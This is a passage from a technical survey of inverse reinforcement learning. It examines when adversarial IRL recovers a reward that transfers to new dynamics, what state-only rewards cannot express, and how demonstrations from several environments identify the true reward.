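*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concedes that nobody can test the rank condition when the dynamics are unknown, but suggests that real environments are irregular enough to satisfy it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports this with random matrix theory, which studies the typical properties of large matrices with random entries. The paper models ignorance about P by treating all sets of transition probabilities from a state as equally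 likely. One singular value of P − I is then exactly zero, and with high probability the other n − 1 are within order n^(−1/4) of 1. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values, so P − I has rank n − 1 and the condition holds. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the calculation.

The mathematics is correct for P, but P is the wrong matrix to study. Under this model, every state can lead to every other in a single step, so there is only one closed group, and this would be true even if all actions were identical. The model is also unlike most real tasks. In a maze of 2,500 squares, for example, each square leads to only a handful of neighbours. An extension of the argument allows for obstacles, which set some probabilities to zero, but it covers changes to relatively few rows of the matrix, and in a maze nearly every row is mostly zeros.

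The idea works better with the matrices that Cao and colleagues identified. If the transition probabilities for just two actions are independent random draws of this kind, each row of T(b) − T(a) rules out a different combination of potentials. With n such rows, only constant potentials remain, so the exact condition holds with probability 1. This fits a result from Fu and colleagues, who found that a state-only reward matched the true one in the same small random environments where their state-action reward failed to transfer. This argument doesn't guarantee the same for a grid or a robot, where the transitions have a regular structure. There one has to compute the differences between the actions, or give the expert a choice, such as staying put, that links the states.

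## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and its transfer experiments

The results on when a reward can be recovered assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. But for a simulated robot with continuous joint angles and speeds, the learner has only some recordings of the expert and a simulator to experiment in. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) for this situation, in the same 2017 paper as their theorems on state-only rewards.

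### Training a discriminator and a learner against each other

AIRL borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake examples and another learns to spot them. Here the fakes are the moves of a learner, an agent with its own policy π. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert. Fu and colleagues give it the form

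D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)),

where f is the function to be learned and π(a|s) is known, because it is the learner's own policy. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, and the program records its moves.
2. The discriminator adjusts f, by logistic regression, to separate these moves from the expert's.
3. The program gives each of the learner's moves the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is high for moves that look like the expert's.
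4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the learner's policy using this reward.

Inserting the formula for D into the reward gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The average of −log π is the entropy of the learner's choice, so the learner maximises f plus this entropy. An entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 maximises its reward plus the entropy of its own choice, so f takes the place of the reward.

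In the S-A-B environment, the expert chooses a in S 86% of the time. If the learner starts by choosing a and b equally often, the best discriminator gives a probability of 0.86/(0.86 + 0.5), or about 63%, that a choice of a came from the expert, and about 22% for a choice of b. The learner receives a reward of 0.54 for a and −1.26 for b, so it chooses a more often. When it reaches 86%, it matches the expert, so the best discriminator gives a probability of one half for every move and both actions earn a reward of zero.

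D is one half when exp f equals π, and π now equals the expert's policy. An unrestricted f therefore equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which for λ = 1 is the expert's advantage. This is the myopic reward, and a new agent trained on it repeats the old policy under any dynamics.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, also trains a policy against a discriminator, but its discriminator does not contain π. As in AIRL, the discriminator's output approaches one half everywhere, which in GAIL leaves nothing to reuse as a reward. AIRL avoids this problem because f has to match π for D to be one half. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator of this form in 2016, but they applied it to whole runs instead of single moves. Fu and colleagues found that version, GAN-GCL, too noisy to learn well.

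### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues restrict f to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The program learns both g and h. The part with h is potential-based shaping, with h as the potential. Because g cannot depend on the action, any difference between two actions in the same state must come from h(s'). After training, the developer keeps g as the reward and discards h.

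Suppose that the environment is deterministic and the true reward is state-only. The expert's advantage is then

r(s) + γV(s') − V(s),

so g = r and h = V give the discriminator exactly the function it needs. For any other solution, the difference between the two versions of f must be zero for every possible move:

(g − r)(s) + γ(h − V)(s') − (h − V)(s) = 0.

The reward g therefore differs from r only by shaping with the potential V − h. In a reward-decomposable environment, this potential must be constant, so h = V + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c for some constant c. Fu and colleagues' Theorem C.1 states this result: g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The theorem describes the best possible f and does not prove that training will find it.

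The S-A-B environment is not reward-decomposable, so AIRL can reach either of the solutions in this table.

| Function | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, correct | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| h, correct | 8.83 | 9.64 | 7.64 |
| g, misleading | 0.9 | 0 | −2 |
| h, misleading | 8.83 | 8.64 | 6.64 |

Both pairs give f the same values: −0.15 for a in S, −1.95 for b in S, and −0.69 in A and B. The discriminator works equally well with either pair, but the misleading g makes an agent stay in S forever once the environment allows it.

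Keeping h would not change the best policy in a new environment, as long as the program computed the shaping from the state the agent actually reached. But h approximates the value function of the old environment, so it would steer a new agent towards the old route at first.

### Why random transitions weaken the result

The value of f depends on an action only through the next state, which may not identify the action when transitions are random. Suppose each action in S leads to the wrong state 10% of the time. The expert then chooses a about 81% of the time, and the ideal f would be −0.21 for a and −1.65 for b. But if the learner lands in A, f is g(S) + γh(A) − h(S) whichever action it chose, so no choice of g and h can produce both values.

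Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. With g = r and h = V, the estimate is correct on average over the next states. But logistic regression does not treat errors in proportion to their size, so errors that average to zero can still shift the solution. Solving this example for the point where neither the discriminator nor the learner would change further gives a learner that chooses a about 74% of the time instead of 81%, and a g that is about 1.4 higher in A than in B, although the true difference is 2.

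The expert's behaviour still determines the difference of 2 between A and B, so a method that knew the transition probabilities would find it from the same data. In this example, going to A is still the best choice under the learned g despite the error. But the theorem no longer guarantees that g is the true reward plus a constant.

### The original transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. When the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, but AIRL's state-action reward failed to transfer.

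The other two tests used the maze with the moved wall and the ant with two disabled front legs. In the maze, the agent had to pass the wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. For these tasks, g was a linear function and h was a small neural network. Each score is the mean true reward over five runs.

| Method | Learned reward depends on | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
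| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy copied with GAIL | No reward reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | Not learned | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward did slightly worse than copying the policy directly, which fits the theory, since training on a reward made of the expert's log-probabilities is another way of copying the expert. Fu and colleagues report that the agent trained on the state-action reward followed the old path into the wall.

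The ant result is more mixed. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant turned to face forward and crawled on its two hind legs. The intact ant had run sideways, so copying could not have produced this gait. With the other learned rewards, the damaged ant did not move forward at all. Yet its score with the state-only reward, 130.3, was only 41% of the score an agent reached with the true reward. Either g was inaccurate or the new agent failed to find the best policy for it, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

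The two GAN-GCL rows provide little evidence about state-only rewards. Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL did poorly even in learning the original task, so it had no good reward to transfer.

Fu and colleagues warn in an appendix that the final reward can be hard to optimise from scratch, which matters for transfer. The discriminator trains on the current learner's moves, so late in training its data contains few beginner's mistakes, and f can stop penalising them. A new agent will make those mistakes. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on moves from the previous 20 rounds.

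### What later tests found

Other researchers soon reused the maze and the disabled ant to test their own methods. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2018) added a term based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. They compared this method with both versions of AIRL and reported that their method almost matched the expert's score on both tasks in all five trials.

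*f-IRL* reports that a method matching how often the agent and the expert visit each state scored 232.5 on the disabled ant, or 74% of the score with the true reward. An older maximum-entropy method scored 145.5. The comparison with AIRL's 130.3 is not quite fair, because that figure is a mean over five runs, while 232.5 is the result of the best run. The number of demonstrations behind AIRL's score is also unknown. The table also lists −29.9 for the policy copied with GAIL, but that score comes from the maze.

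Some results that look like replications do not test whether the learned reward transfers. In *oIRL* (2020), which divides a task among several sub-policies, each with its own reward, the experimenters moved the trained policy itself to a new body instead of training a new policy on the learned reward. The scores therefore measure how well a policy works after a change of body. On an ant with one shortened leg, AIRL scored 134.3, against 335.4 for training on the true reward. On an ant with legs of double length, AIRL scored −11.6, against 142.9 for the true reward.

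In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL with one that needs less data. A new agent could not learn to walk from the resulting reward on the disabled ant, though the method worked on another modified ant that Arnob considered easier to control. In the maze, agents reached the goal, but their scores varied widely between runs. Arnob did not tune the settings for each environment and suggested that doing so might reduce the variation. According to Zhang and colleagues, two other groups reported poor transfer with AIRL in 2022.

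### Whether the training algorithm is to blame

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the failures they reviewed all came from studies that had changed the algorithm used to train the learner. Fu and colleagues had used trust region policy optimisation, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from moves made by the current policy. The later studies used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores old moves and learns from them repeatedly. SAC made AIRL better at imitating the expert, but the resulting rewards transferred badly.

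The proposed remedy uses a different algorithm at each stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm, trains the learner while AIRL recovers the reward. SAC then trains the new agent in the new environment, where the reward no longer has to be recovered and SAC's data efficiency is an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC on five transfers, with five runs each:

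- from the original maze to one with the wall on the other side
- from the original maze to one with several walls
- from a maze with two walls to the one with several
- from the normal ant to the disabled one
- from the normal ant to one with legs twice as long.

In all five tests, a new agent trained with SAC on a reward learned with PPO came close to an agent trained with SAC on the true reward. Using PPO for both stages worked well only in the first test. When the reward was learned with SAC, transfer was poor whichever algorithm trained the new agent. Rewards learned with PPO and SAC can be compared while keeping the algorithm that trains the new agent the same, so the difference in transfer is good evidence that the choice of reward-learning algorithm matters.

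The results also changed little when the set-up varied. The two transfers to the maze with several walls gave similar scores, although the rewards came from different mazes. Rewards saved at six points during the last million training steps all worked about equally well, so the result did not depend on choosing a particular one. The ant's reward needed about 9 million steps of training and was still changing after 4 million. A researcher who stopped training early could mistake an unfinished reward for one that does not transfer.

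Why SAC produces worse rewards is less clear. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames the entropy bonus that SAC adds to the reward. It derives a recovered reward with the extra term

γα E[log π(a'|s')],

where α is the size of SAC's bonus and a' is the expert's next action. This term depends on the expert's policy, and so on the old dynamics. The argument assumes that PPO has no such bonus. But the reward in AIRL is f − log π, which includes an entropy bonus whatever algorithm trains the learner. SAC adds a second one. The learner then copies the expert only if f equals (1 + α) log π, apart from shaping, while the discriminator still pushes f towards log π. The two cannot both be satisfied, so some distortion is likely, though not for quite the reason that the paper gives.

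Zhang and colleagues present the same five transfers in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* but give a different explanation. They argue that off-policy algorithms have to correct for the difference between the current policy and the one that chose a stored action, which these algorithms do by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The ratio averages 1 but varies, which makes the updates noisier and the recovered reward less accurate. This describes some off-policy algorithms, but standard SAC does not use the ratio. It learns the value of the stored action directly and draws only the next action from the current policy.

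They reached this explanation partly by elimination. They had concluded that nearly every environment satisfies their rank condition, so they looked for the fault in the training algorithm. But satisfying the rank condition does not ensure that a reward can be recovered, and the environment may still be the cause in other tasks.

Testing an off-policy algorithm without an entropy bonus could help decide between the two explanations. If its rewards transferred well, the bonus would be the likely cause of the poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but the learner's training signal faded before it could imitate the expert, so the experiment was inconclusive. Another possible explanation is the forgetting that Fu and colleagues described. A learner that imitates well from early on makes fewer mistakes for the discriminator to train on, and the reward may then give a new agent little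 guidance after a bad move.

### A test on recorded voyages

Nearly all of these experiments used artificial experts, but in *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo and tanker ships in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres wide. A ship can stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one, and its reward can depend on ice, wind, waves, the position of the goal and the type of ship. To test a reward, they froze it and trained an agent on it from scratch with PPO.

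With the state-only g from standard AIRL, the new agent reached its destination in about 81% of test voyages, more than with any other reward. The success rate was 59% with a version that didn't split the reward into g and h, and 9% with random movement. The map was the same in training and testing, so this measures whether a reward can train a new agent, but not whether it still works when the dynamics change.

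The difference between 81% and 59% may not come from the split alone, because the version without the split also leaves π out of the discriminator and uses the discriminator's raw output as the reward. As with GAIL, this output would be the same for every move if the learner imitated the expert perfectly, so the reward is useful only because training stops short of that point.

Reaching the destination is also an easy test to pass. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes with the reward from the version without the split, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. A simple linear reward was worse at predicting the ships' next moves and at training new agents, but it produced the most realistic routes, at about 77% of the correct length. Lost return can't be calculated because nobody knows the captains' true reward, and no single score can replace it.

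## What a state-only reward cannot express, and the alternatives

Learning a state-only reward gives the right behaviour in new environments only if the true reward also depends only on the state, and many objectives don't. A runner wants to save energy, and a courier must not forge a customer's signature. Both objectives depend on the action taken, whatever state it leads to.

If the learner allows rewards that depend on actions, the true reward is among the candidates, but the learner cannot identify it from an expert's behaviour in one environment. Restricting the candidates to state-only rewards may leave just one that fits the behaviour (up to a constant), but it may be wrong.

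With n states and k actions, a state-action reward has nk unknowns, n more than an entropy-regularised expert's policy can determine. A state-only reward has n unknowns, so the policy usually provides more data than is needed to determine them. On the grid of 100 squares with four moves, a state-only reward must fit the policy's 300 independent probabilities with 100 unknowns.

Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues tests whether a state-only explanation exists. The surplus makes this test strict, because one value function has to satisfy an equation for each of those numbers. A randomly chosen policy would almost never satisfy all 300 equations on the grid, so a policy that does is some evidence for a state-only reward. The test is weaker in small environments, where few of the equations constrain anything.

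### How a state-only fit hides the cost of an action

Suppose the true reward is r(s) − c(s,a), where c is the cost of taking action a in state s. If a₀ is the action used for comparison, the expert's choices then satisfy

λ log( π(a|s)/π(a₀|s) ) = γ( E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,a₀] ) − ( c(s,a) − c(s,a₀) ).

A state-only fit lacks the last term, so it can match the left-hand side only by using a different value function, one that undervalues the states that penalized actions lead to.

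Suppose that in the S-A-B environment, action a takes effort in S, which reduces its reward by 2. Going to A instead of B is worth 1.8, so the expert now prefers b by 0.2 and, with λ = 1, chooses it 55% of the time. A state-only reward fits this behavior exactly if B is worth 0.22 more than A. The policy passes the test in Theorem 5, and the learner infers that the expert prefers being in B to being in A, although the true rewards are still 1 in A and −1 in B.

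If someone then swaps the exits, b leads to A without effort, and always choosing b returns 4.74. An agent with the state-only reward chooses a, makes the effort and arrives in B. Its true return is (−2 − 0.9)/0.19 ≈ −15.26. Here, copying the expert's more frequent action would have given a higher return than learning a state-only reward.

The test does detect a penalty on an action if the penalty applies in a state where the choice of action has no other effect. Suppose action a reduces the reward by 1 point in every state. A state-only reward would require an even split between the actions in state A, but the expert chooses a only 27% of the time, so no state-only reward fits.

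For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest finding the value function that best fits the equations by least squares, and calculating a state-action reward from it. This reward depends only slightly on actions. In the example it correctly gives action a a penalty of 1 in A and B, but it gives no penalty in S, where a difference between A and B can explain the choice instead. It therefore puts A only 0.89 above B, although the true difference is 2.

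A learner that assumes each action has the same penalty in every state does better. From the choices in A, it can infer that a has a penalty of 1. The expert's preference for a in S is 0.8, so going to A must be worth 1.8 before the penalty, which gives the correct difference of 2. The assumption is plausible for the energy a motor uses, but not for an action that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

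A state-only reward cannot prohibit an action that leads to the same state as a permitted one. Suppose a courier can get a signature by asking the customer or by forging it, and the state records only that someone has signed for the parcel. If both actions take equally long, the reward cannot distinguish them. An honest courier almost never forges, but an entropy-regularised agent trained on this reward would forge half the signatures. If forging were faster in a new city, an agent rewarded for signatures would prefer it.

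### The cost in imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues measured how well AIRL imitates an expert in an unchanged environment, using either a state-only or a state-action reward. They gave it 50 demonstrations per task and averaged five runs. They recommend the state-action reward for this purpose because the reward does not have to transfer. Luo, Cao and Yu repeated the comparison with eight demonstrations per task in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022). The tasks include balancing a pendulum and making simulated bodies swim, hop, walk or run.

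| Study | Task | Expert | State-action reward | State-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Pendulum | −179.6 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Swimmer | 141.1 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | Ant | 1537.9 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | Half-Cheetah | 1811.2 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | Hopper | 3315.9 | 3226.3 | 3245.8 |
| Luo and colleagues | Ant | 2958.4 | 3139.4 | 2719.1 |
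| Luo and colleagues | Half-Cheetah | 3930.2 | 4096.0 | 4245.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Walker2d | 3272.1 | 3400.3 | 2150.4 |

In the original benchmark, the state-only restriction cut the score by about half on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and by 12% on Ant. This may be because the true rewards penalise effort, which a state-only reward cannot express. Fu and colleagues do not give the reward formulas, so we cannot confirm this from their paper.

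The later results make a penalty on motor commands an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. Luo and colleagues use the task names from version 2 in Gym, OpenAI's library of test environments. The code for those tasks does subtract a penalty proportional to the squared motor commands, with a factor of 0.5 for Ant, 0.1 for Half-Cheetah and 0.001 for Hopper and Walker2d. But the state-only reward did slightly better than the state-action reward on Half-Cheetah and much worse on Walker2d, where the penalty is tiny.

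The form of the learned functions may matter more. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for the reward term g, while Luo and colleagues used a neural network with three hidden layers. A linear state-only g may have been too simple for Half-Cheetah, but this is a guess, because neither study varied only the size of the network. The scores show that a state-only reward can make imitation worse, but they do not measure how much of the loss comes from missing action costs.

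### Adding the last action to the state

One reply is that any reward becomes state-only if the state contains enough information. The courier's state could record whether the signature is forged, and the runner's state could include the last action, so that the agent is penalised for effort one step later. This makes the objective expressible, but it also creates new states, and the expert's behaviour has to determine the reward in each of them.

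If the state includes the last action, n ordinary states and k actions give nk enlarged states, each a pair of an ordinary state and the action that preceded it. A potential can have a different value in each enlarged state. Under the exact condition of Cao and colleagues, shaping is undetectable if the expected potential of the next enlarged state is the same for every action. This gives k − 1 equations for each ordinary state, because the last action does not affect what happens next. With nk unknowns and n(k − 1) equations, at least n numbers remain free, as many as for a state-action reward.

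For example, suppose a heavy door connects two rooms, and in either room the agent can wait or push through to the other. The reward is 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, and pushing costs 1 point. An ordinary state-only reward would be unique up to a constant here, because from room 1 the agent can reach either room, but it could not express the cost of pushing. Once the state includes the last action, the reward can express the cost, as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 points paid one step late. But the expert's behaviour now fits both of these rewards:

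| Room and last action | True reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, waited | 0 | −0.2 |
| Room 1, pushed | −1.11 | 0.69 |
| Room 2, waited | 1 | 1 |
| Room 2, pushed | −0.11 | −2.11 |

The two rewards differ by shaping with a potential of 2 for "room 1, waited" and "room 2, pushed" and 0 for the other two states. From each room, both actions lead to the same potential, so the expert has no reason to behave differently under the two rewards.

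Suppose the door jams while the agent is in room 1. Pushing leaves the agent where it is, but the second reward gives it 0.69 points for each attempt and −0.2 for waiting. The agent therefore pushes forever and earns a true return of −10, whereas waiting would earn 0.

Assuming that pushing costs the same in both rooms removes this ambiguity. The table compares the options for the original two rooms.

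| Assumed form of the reward | Can it penalise pushing? | What the expert's behaviour leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the room only | No | A constant |
| Room reward minus a fixed cost for each action | Yes, by the same amount in both rooms | A constant |
| Depends on the room and the action | Yes | A constant and one more number |
| Depends on the room and the last action | Yes | A constant and one more number |

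Adding a single fact to the state, such as whether a signature is forged, creates fewer new states than adding the last action taken. Whether the reward can then be recovered depends on the environment, and a designer can check by running the exact test on the enlarged set of states.

### Removing information about the dynamics

Luo and colleagues tried to keep action terms without assuming a particular form for them. Their method, Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator-Ensemble Reward Learning (DARL), builds on the idea that a state-action reward can contain shaping only if it implicitly predicts the next state. If the reward's inputs contain no information about the next state, the reward cannot contain this kind of shaping.

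DARL trains a discriminator as GAIL does, but on features of the state and action instead of the state and action themselves. Two neural networks, called encoders, produce these features, one from the state and the other from the action. Another network predicts the next state from the features. The encoders are trained to help the discriminator tell the expert from the learner while making the next state hard to predict. For the second goal, training reduces an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the features and the next state, a measure of how much information one gives about the other. A weight, η, sets how much this goal counts.

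The other half of DARL deals with forgetting, which Fu and colleagues had tried to reduce by keeping the moves of earlier learners. Luo and colleagues found that on Half-Cheetah, the discriminator at the end of GAIL training rewarded poor running more than good running, because it had adapted to a learner that no longer ran poorly. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator and encoders every five rounds, about 100 copies in all, and averages their rewards.

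Luo and colleagues tested the rewards on Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Ant under changed gravity. They drew 20 gravity values between 5.3 and 18.0 (normal is about 9.8) and used one for each training run of the simulated body. For each update of the new agent's policy, they compared whether the policy had improved under the learned reward with whether it had improved under the true reward.

| Reward | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
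|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| AIRL, state only | 57% | 29% | 56% | 61% |
| AIRL, state and action | 53% | 51% | 24% | 42% |

Agents trained on DARL's reward earned nearly as much return as agents trained on the true reward and did at least as well as policies copied from the old environment, while agents trained on the other learned rewards failed.

Only DARL averaged many discriminators, so comparing it with AIRL does not isolate the effect of removing dynamics information. A separate test on Half-Cheetah isolated that effect by setting η to zero, which kept the averaging but stopped hiding the next state. The resulting reward could still train an agent under normal gravity, but under changed gravity the agent learned nothing. This is good evidence that hiding the next state helped in that task.

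DARL may not work as well elsewhere. No theorem shows that it removes shaping and keeps the true reward. A runner's speed, for instance, helps to predict its next state but also largely determines the reward. Removing all information about the next state would remove the speed too, so η has to be small enough to leave some in. Luo and colleagues report that results are sensitive to η, and they used values from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d to 1 for Ant. Someone who does not know the true reward has no obvious way to choose η.

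The method can also discard the action terms it is supposed to keep. In S-A-B, the two actions lead from S to different states, so any feature that distinguishes them there helps predict the next state. If a large η removes that feature, the reward can no longer include the effort that a requires.

Changed gravity is also a milder test than swapped exits, since the body still has to run in the same direction with roughly the same movements. When Luo and colleagues also changed the joint damping, DARL's reward for Ant led to a much lower score than copying the old policy. They suggest that Ant's many state and action variables make it harder to separate out the dynamics.

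### Keeping all the rewards that fit

Instead of narrowing down the rewards in advance, a learner can keep every reward that fits the data and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. For transfer, this is the policy π that minimises

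max over all rewards r that fit of [ (best return under r and T') − (return of π under r and T') ].

If the true reward is among those that fit the data, the loss cannot exceed the minimum worst-case loss. The method allows rewards that depend on actions, but it requires limits on their size, because otherwise shaping of any size fits the data and the worst-case loss can be infinite.

In S-A-B, suppose the learner knows only that all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let x be the reward for a in S minus the reward for b. The original expert's behaviour is consistent with any x from 0, the true value, to 2. After the exits are swapped, b is better than a by 1.8 − 2x, which ranges from 1.8 to −2.2. Always choosing a could lose up to 1.8/0.19 ≈ 9.47, and always choosing b could lose up to 2.2/0.19 ≈ 11.58. Choosing b 45% of the time minimises the worst-case loss, at 5.21.

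This is safer than picking an arbitrary reward from the set, but the agent's choice is close to random. The guarantee is still useful, because the developer can learn from it that the data are too weak for this transfer.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses the simpler problem of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. In their example, a road has three lanes containing balls, squares and triangles, and a simulated person gives six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons). The true difference in return between always steering right and always steering left is 0.39. The rewards that fit the feedback allow any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, even the robust estimate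 does not establish which policy the person prefers.

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and is hard to compute in general. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2026) therefore minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit. The best possible return under each reward does not depend on the chosen policy, so this is equivalent to maximising the average return. Because returns are sums of rewards, the average return is the return under the average reward, or centroid. A standard planning algorithm can then find the policy.

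The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any data. They instead limit the size of the values and advantages that a reward produces, which makes all the policies they consider equally likely. The centroid then has a simple formula, which follows from the general form that Cao and colleagues gave for the rewards that fit:

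r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

With these limits, each v(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. This leaves λ log π(a|s), the myopic reward that Fu and colleagues rejected for transfer. For a perfect expert, the centroid assigns 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other in the states the expert visits, so it is also a record of the policy.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge the earlier criticism but defend the reward as the choice with the smallest average loss when nothing else is known. They also show that it can be estimated from recordings, without a simulator. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, they reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. Agents trained on the centroids tended to repeat the expert's actions where they could, even though those actions now moved them the opposite way.

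Averaging therefore makes the learner copy the expert, because under these weights a reward for going to A and a reward for choosing a are equally plausible. A learner who put all the weight on state-only rewards would conclude that A is better than B and switch to b once the exits were swapped. Switching would be right if the expert wanted to be in A, but not if the expert wanted to perform action a for its own sake. The expert's behaviour in the original S-A-B environment fits both explanations, so the weights have to be chosen using other knowledge about the task or demonstrations in a different environment.

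## Recovering a transferable reward from several environments

Observing an expert in a second environment can provide information about the reward that the first did not. In state S of S-A-B, the expert's preference for a over b combines x, the difference in reward between those actions in S, with y, the difference in reward between A and B. This preference is x + 0.9y in the original environment and x − 0.9y when the exits are swapped, so a learner who observes both can solve for x and y.

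With λ = 1, the expert for whom action a takes 2 points of effort in S chooses a about 45% of the time in the original environment and about 2% after the swap. These rates correspond to preferences of −0.2 and −3.8. Adding the two equations gives 2x = −4, and subtracting them gives 1.8y = 3.6, so x = −2 and y = 2. The learner therefore finds both the effort and the true difference of 2 between A and B, whereas a state-only fit to the original behaviour put B above A.

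A different discount factor can replace the swap. An expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 has a preference of x + 0.5y = −1 in the original environment. Subtracting this from x + 0.9y = −0.2 gives 0.4y = 0.8, so y is again 2.

### Two policies and two value functions

Cao and colleagues proved the general result as their Theorem 2. Suppose two experts share a state-action reward but act under dynamics T₁ and T₂ with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Each policy alone fits one reward for every choice of value function, so the shared reward must satisfy

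r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')]

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')],

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state under T₁ and T₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

( v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] ) − ( v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')] ) = λ log( π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s) ).

The learner can observe the right-hand side. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations for the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ for which

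w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for every state and action.

Such a pair describes a change to the reward that counts as shaping in both environments, so neither expert's behaviour reveals it. Suitable constants always satisfy the equation. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if at least one function in every solution is constant. In that case the behaviour fixes one of the value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. The equations relating the reward to the two policies may also have no solution, in which case no single reward explains both policies.

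For example, suppose the learner watches an expert with the true S-A-B rewards (0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B) in the original environment and in a second one where b leaves the agent where it is. With λ = 1, the expert in the second environment moves from S to A about 71% of the time, and in A it stays about 71% of the time. Both figures correspond to a preference of 0.9. The learner can then work out the reward in five steps:

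1. In the original environment, both actions lead from A to S and the expert chooses them equally often, so they earn the same reward in A. The same holds in B.
2. In the second environment, the expert in A prefers staying to returning to S by 0.9. The immediate rewards are equal, so being in A must be worth 1 more than being in S.
3. From S, the expert prefers moving to A by 0.9. The difference in value already accounts for this, so a and b earn the same reward in S.
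4. From either S or A, the agent can reach the same two states next. The difference of 1 in value is therefore a difference in reward.
5. In the original environment, the preference of 1.8 for a in S cannot come from the actions themselves, so the reward in A must be 2 higher than in B.

The learner infers that the reward depends only on the state, without assuming this in advance. The misleading rewards 0.9, 0 and −2 fit the original behaviour perfectly, but an expert with those rewards would move from S to A only 31% of the time in the second environment.

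### A test for pairs of environments

It is hard to tell by inspection whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a calculation. For each action a, write the two matrices

I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a)

side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. It has 2n columns, and the missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal. With three environments, a larger matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

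S-A-B has three states, so a pair of environments needs rank 5. The table combines the original environment with different second ones.

| Second environment | Rank | What stays undetermined besides a constant |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 3 | Two numbers |
| The original with a discount factor of 0.5 | 4 | The reward in S relative to A and B |
| Exits swapped | 4 | The reward in S relative to A and B |
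| b in S leaves the agent in S | 4 | Whether the expert likes A or likes choosing a in S |
| b leaves the agent where it is in every state | 5 | Nothing |

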